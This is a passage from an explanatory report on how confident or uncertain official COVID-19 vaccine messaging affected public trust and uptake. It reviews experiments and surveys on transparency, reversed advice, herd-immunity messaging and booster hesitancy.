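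Critics thought overstatement would do more harm than good. Peter Bach, a health policy expert, said Walensky's claim would help sceptics who believed the government was "sugarcoating the science". The risk of a reversal was foreseeable, because her data covered only the first months of vaccination and the FDA had already warned about waning and variants. She could have said "Vaccinated people are much less likely to catch the virus", which is just as easy to understand and would have needed less correction after Delta. Caveats are easily dropped, as in Morris's own defence, which described vaccinated people as "100% protected" from severe disease and death.

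### Experiments on openness and uncertainty

Whether honesty about a vaccine reduces uptake depends on what there is to disclose. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 Americans and Danes. Openness about a vaccine's unfavourable features made people less willing to take it but raised their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance did not increase acceptance, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories. In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen argued that authorities can still reason with people whose doubts rest on facts.

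That is a problem for a government trying to vaccinate people during a deadly wave, but studies that used the actual facts about COVID-19 vaccines found a smaller effect or none. *Effect of Information about COVID-19 Vaccine Effectiveness and Side Effects* reports two British experiments, with 2,097 and 2,217 people. Detailed trial results, including side effects, did not significantly change intentions to get vaccinated. Messages about the vaccines' limits and the need for continued precautions did not significantly change those intentions either, but they also did not make people more likely to plan such precautions.

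In April 2021, another British trial gave 2,928 adults either a message written to persuade or a more balanced account of the evidence, according to The Communication Initiative. Readers found the balanced message no less trustworthy than the persuasive one, and people with neutral or negative views of the vaccine found it slightly more trustworthy, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reports.

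Expressing too much doubt can make people warier of vaccines. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) describes an experiment with nearly 3,000 Americans on the CDC's text about vaccines and autism. The older text said there was no link, and the 2025 version said a link could not be ruled out. People who read the newer text thought vaccines were riskier, were less willing to take them and trusted the health authority less. Stated doubt should match the evidence. Research had largely settled the autism question but had not settled the question of COVID-19 transmission in early 2021, so messages about transmission called for more caution than messages about autism.

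### When a confident claim turns out to be wrong

The closest experimental parallel to the events of 2021 is a study of 328 British adults conducted in November 2020. In *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022) asked them to imagine a government announcement about a new vaccine. One group heard that the vaccine was 60% effective and that the government would be able to lift restrictions. The other heard that it was between 50 and 70% effective, that better data were not yet available, and that the government might be able to lift restrictions. Both groups then learned that, according to the best research, the vaccine's effectiveness was nearer to 40%.

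After the announcement, the two groups were equally trusting and equally willing to get vaccinated, so certainty brought no benefit even at first. After the correction, trust and willingness each fell 0.34 standard deviations further in the group that had heard the certain version. If one person is picked at random from each group, there is about a 60% chance that the one who heard the certain version lost more trust, where 50% would mean no difference.

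Both statements were wrong, since the true figure of 40% was outside the cautious range as well, but the cautious one did less damage. The experiment cannot show which part of the wording helped, because the cautious version also explained why the estimate was imprecise. Willingness fell in both groups, and the shared fall was far larger than the extra fall in the group given the certain version, so the bad news itself mattered much more than the wording.

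Wingen, Posten and Dohle (2025), in *No evidence for causal effects of trust in science on intentions*, tested whether losing trust in scientists in turn makes people less willing to get vaccinated. In experiments in the spring and summer of 2021, they showed unvaccinated Germans ten real statements that scientists had made about the pandemic. One group saw eight statements that had turned out to be right and two that had turned out to be wrong, and the other group saw two right and eight wrong. In a pretest, the mostly wrong statements clearly lowered trust in scientists, but they did not reduce people's intentions to get vaccinated, wear masks or keep their distance. In the first experiment, the group with less trust was even slightly more willing to get vaccinated and wear masks, perhaps because the scientists' errors made the virus seem more frightening.

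The two results are compatible, because the false claim in the British study was about the vaccine and correcting it gave people a direct reason to want the vaccine less, whereas Wingen and colleagues left out statements about protective measures. A few minutes of reading also may not affect behaviour the way years of disappointment do. The Wingen study still weakens the common assumption that any loss of trust in scientists will reduce vaccination.

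Experiments on reversed advice had similar results. Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Endorsements vs. information*, tested the effect of CDC's mask guidance on 30,857 Americans in June 2021 and on 33,088 in September, after the agency had changed it. In both months the guidance had a similar effect on Democrats and Republicans, with any difference smaller than five percentage points, which suggests that the reversal did not turn Republicans in particular against CDC's advice. In April 2021, endorsements from Biden and Barack Obama made unvaccinated people, including Democrats, less willing to take a vaccine.

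### Does explaining herd immunity help?

Fauci worried that a high threshold would put people off vaccination. *Social nudges for vaccination* (Lazić, Kalinova and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence on this. In October and November 2020, 543 British residents considered a fictitious disease, and half of them first read a short text and watched an animation about how vaccination protects others. This raised their intention to get vaccinated, but explained only about 1.3% of the variation in intention between people. An earlier study of 2,107 people in seven countries had found a somewhat larger effect. The review *Lessons from COVID-19 for behavioural and communication interventions to enhance vaccine uptake* adds that for COVID-19 the effect was stronger when the message also aroused empathy for vulnerable people.

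Some participants were also told that 90% of people had to take the vaccine to stop the disease. This had no observable effect on their intentions. The result does not support the idea that such a high figure discourages people, but the comparison included only about 270 participants and could have missed a small effect. It also compared 90% with no figure, not with 70%.

All these experiments measured trust, attitudes or intentions, and none recorded whether anyone got vaccinated. The Swedish payment trial showed that a message can raise intentions without increasing uptake much.

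### Did broken promises reduce trust and booster uptake?

Some people say official messages made them trust vaccines less. In *The impact of nontransparent health communication during the COVID-19 pandemic*, almost 35% of 763 vaccine-hesitant people reported that communication from scientists and politicians made them more sceptical of vaccines in general. About 61% of those felt that key information was missing. Older New Yorkers interviewed for *Information Consumption, Trust Dynamics and COVID-19 Vaccine Hesitancy among Older Adults* said the need for boosters had damaged their earlier belief in the vaccines. These accounts are credible, but people are often poor judges of what changed their minds, and the first study covered only people who were already hesitant.

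Surveys also link booster uptake to beliefs about infection. *Factors affecting hesitancy toward COVID-19 vaccine booster doses in Canada* found that 37% of people with a booster thought the vaccines prevented infection by every variant, compared with 15% of people without one. The gap could arise because people disappointed by infections after vaccination skipped the booster, or because people tend to think well of a vaccine they have just taken. Since the more optimistic belief was also less accurate, the finding suggests that exaggeration may support uptake for as long as people believe it.

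The trends do not show a general collapse of trust. In *Changes in Confidence, Feelings, and Perceived Necessity Concerning COVID-19 Booster*, the share of people who were confident in the vaccines fell only from 67.2% in 2021 to 61.4% in 2022. In Britain, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues (2023) surveyed more than 2,000 adults for *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* and found that average trust had risen during the pandemic, while opinions had moved further apart. American vaccine uptake fell much more steeply than confidence, by about three quarters between the primary series and the updated booster, and stayed low for the next two seasons.

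Lower perceived risk probably explains more of that drop than broken promises do. Older and younger Americans heard the same claims in 2021, yet 43% of people over 65 took the updated booster, compared with about 12% of everyone younger. *Drivers of the Intention to Receive a COVID-19 Booster Vaccine* found that concern about the virus predicted booster intentions in both Britain and Australia, as did side effects from the last dose and trust in the vaccines. Age also affected eligibility and doctors' advice, so the gap does not reflect fear alone.

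Partisanship explains much of the initial refusal of the vaccine. The gap between Republicans and Democrats was already wide in December 2020, before Walensky or Biden had promised anything. But partisanship cannot explain most of the drop in uptake between the primary series and the updated booster, because the vaccinated people who skipped the booster far outnumbered all vaccinated Republicans.

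Trust in the CDC had also suffered before the vaccines existed. *COVID-19 and Masking Disparities* found furious posts on the agency's Facebook page after it first advised healthy people not to wear masks and then told everyone to wear them. Even if officials had been perfectly cautious, the public would have seen that vaccinated people were catching Delta and Omicron. Many people would have lost interest in boosters because the vaccines no longer prevented infection well, as both groups did in the experiment by Batteux and colleagues.

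Some of the distrust in the past year may come from CDC's change to its public position on vaccines and autism on 19 November 2025, which Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) describes. The change came too late to affect the booster campaigns of 2022 to 2024. But the Copenhagen experiment suggests that the new text lowers trust by itself, so researchers cannot use a 2026 survey to separate its effect from that of the promises made in 2021.
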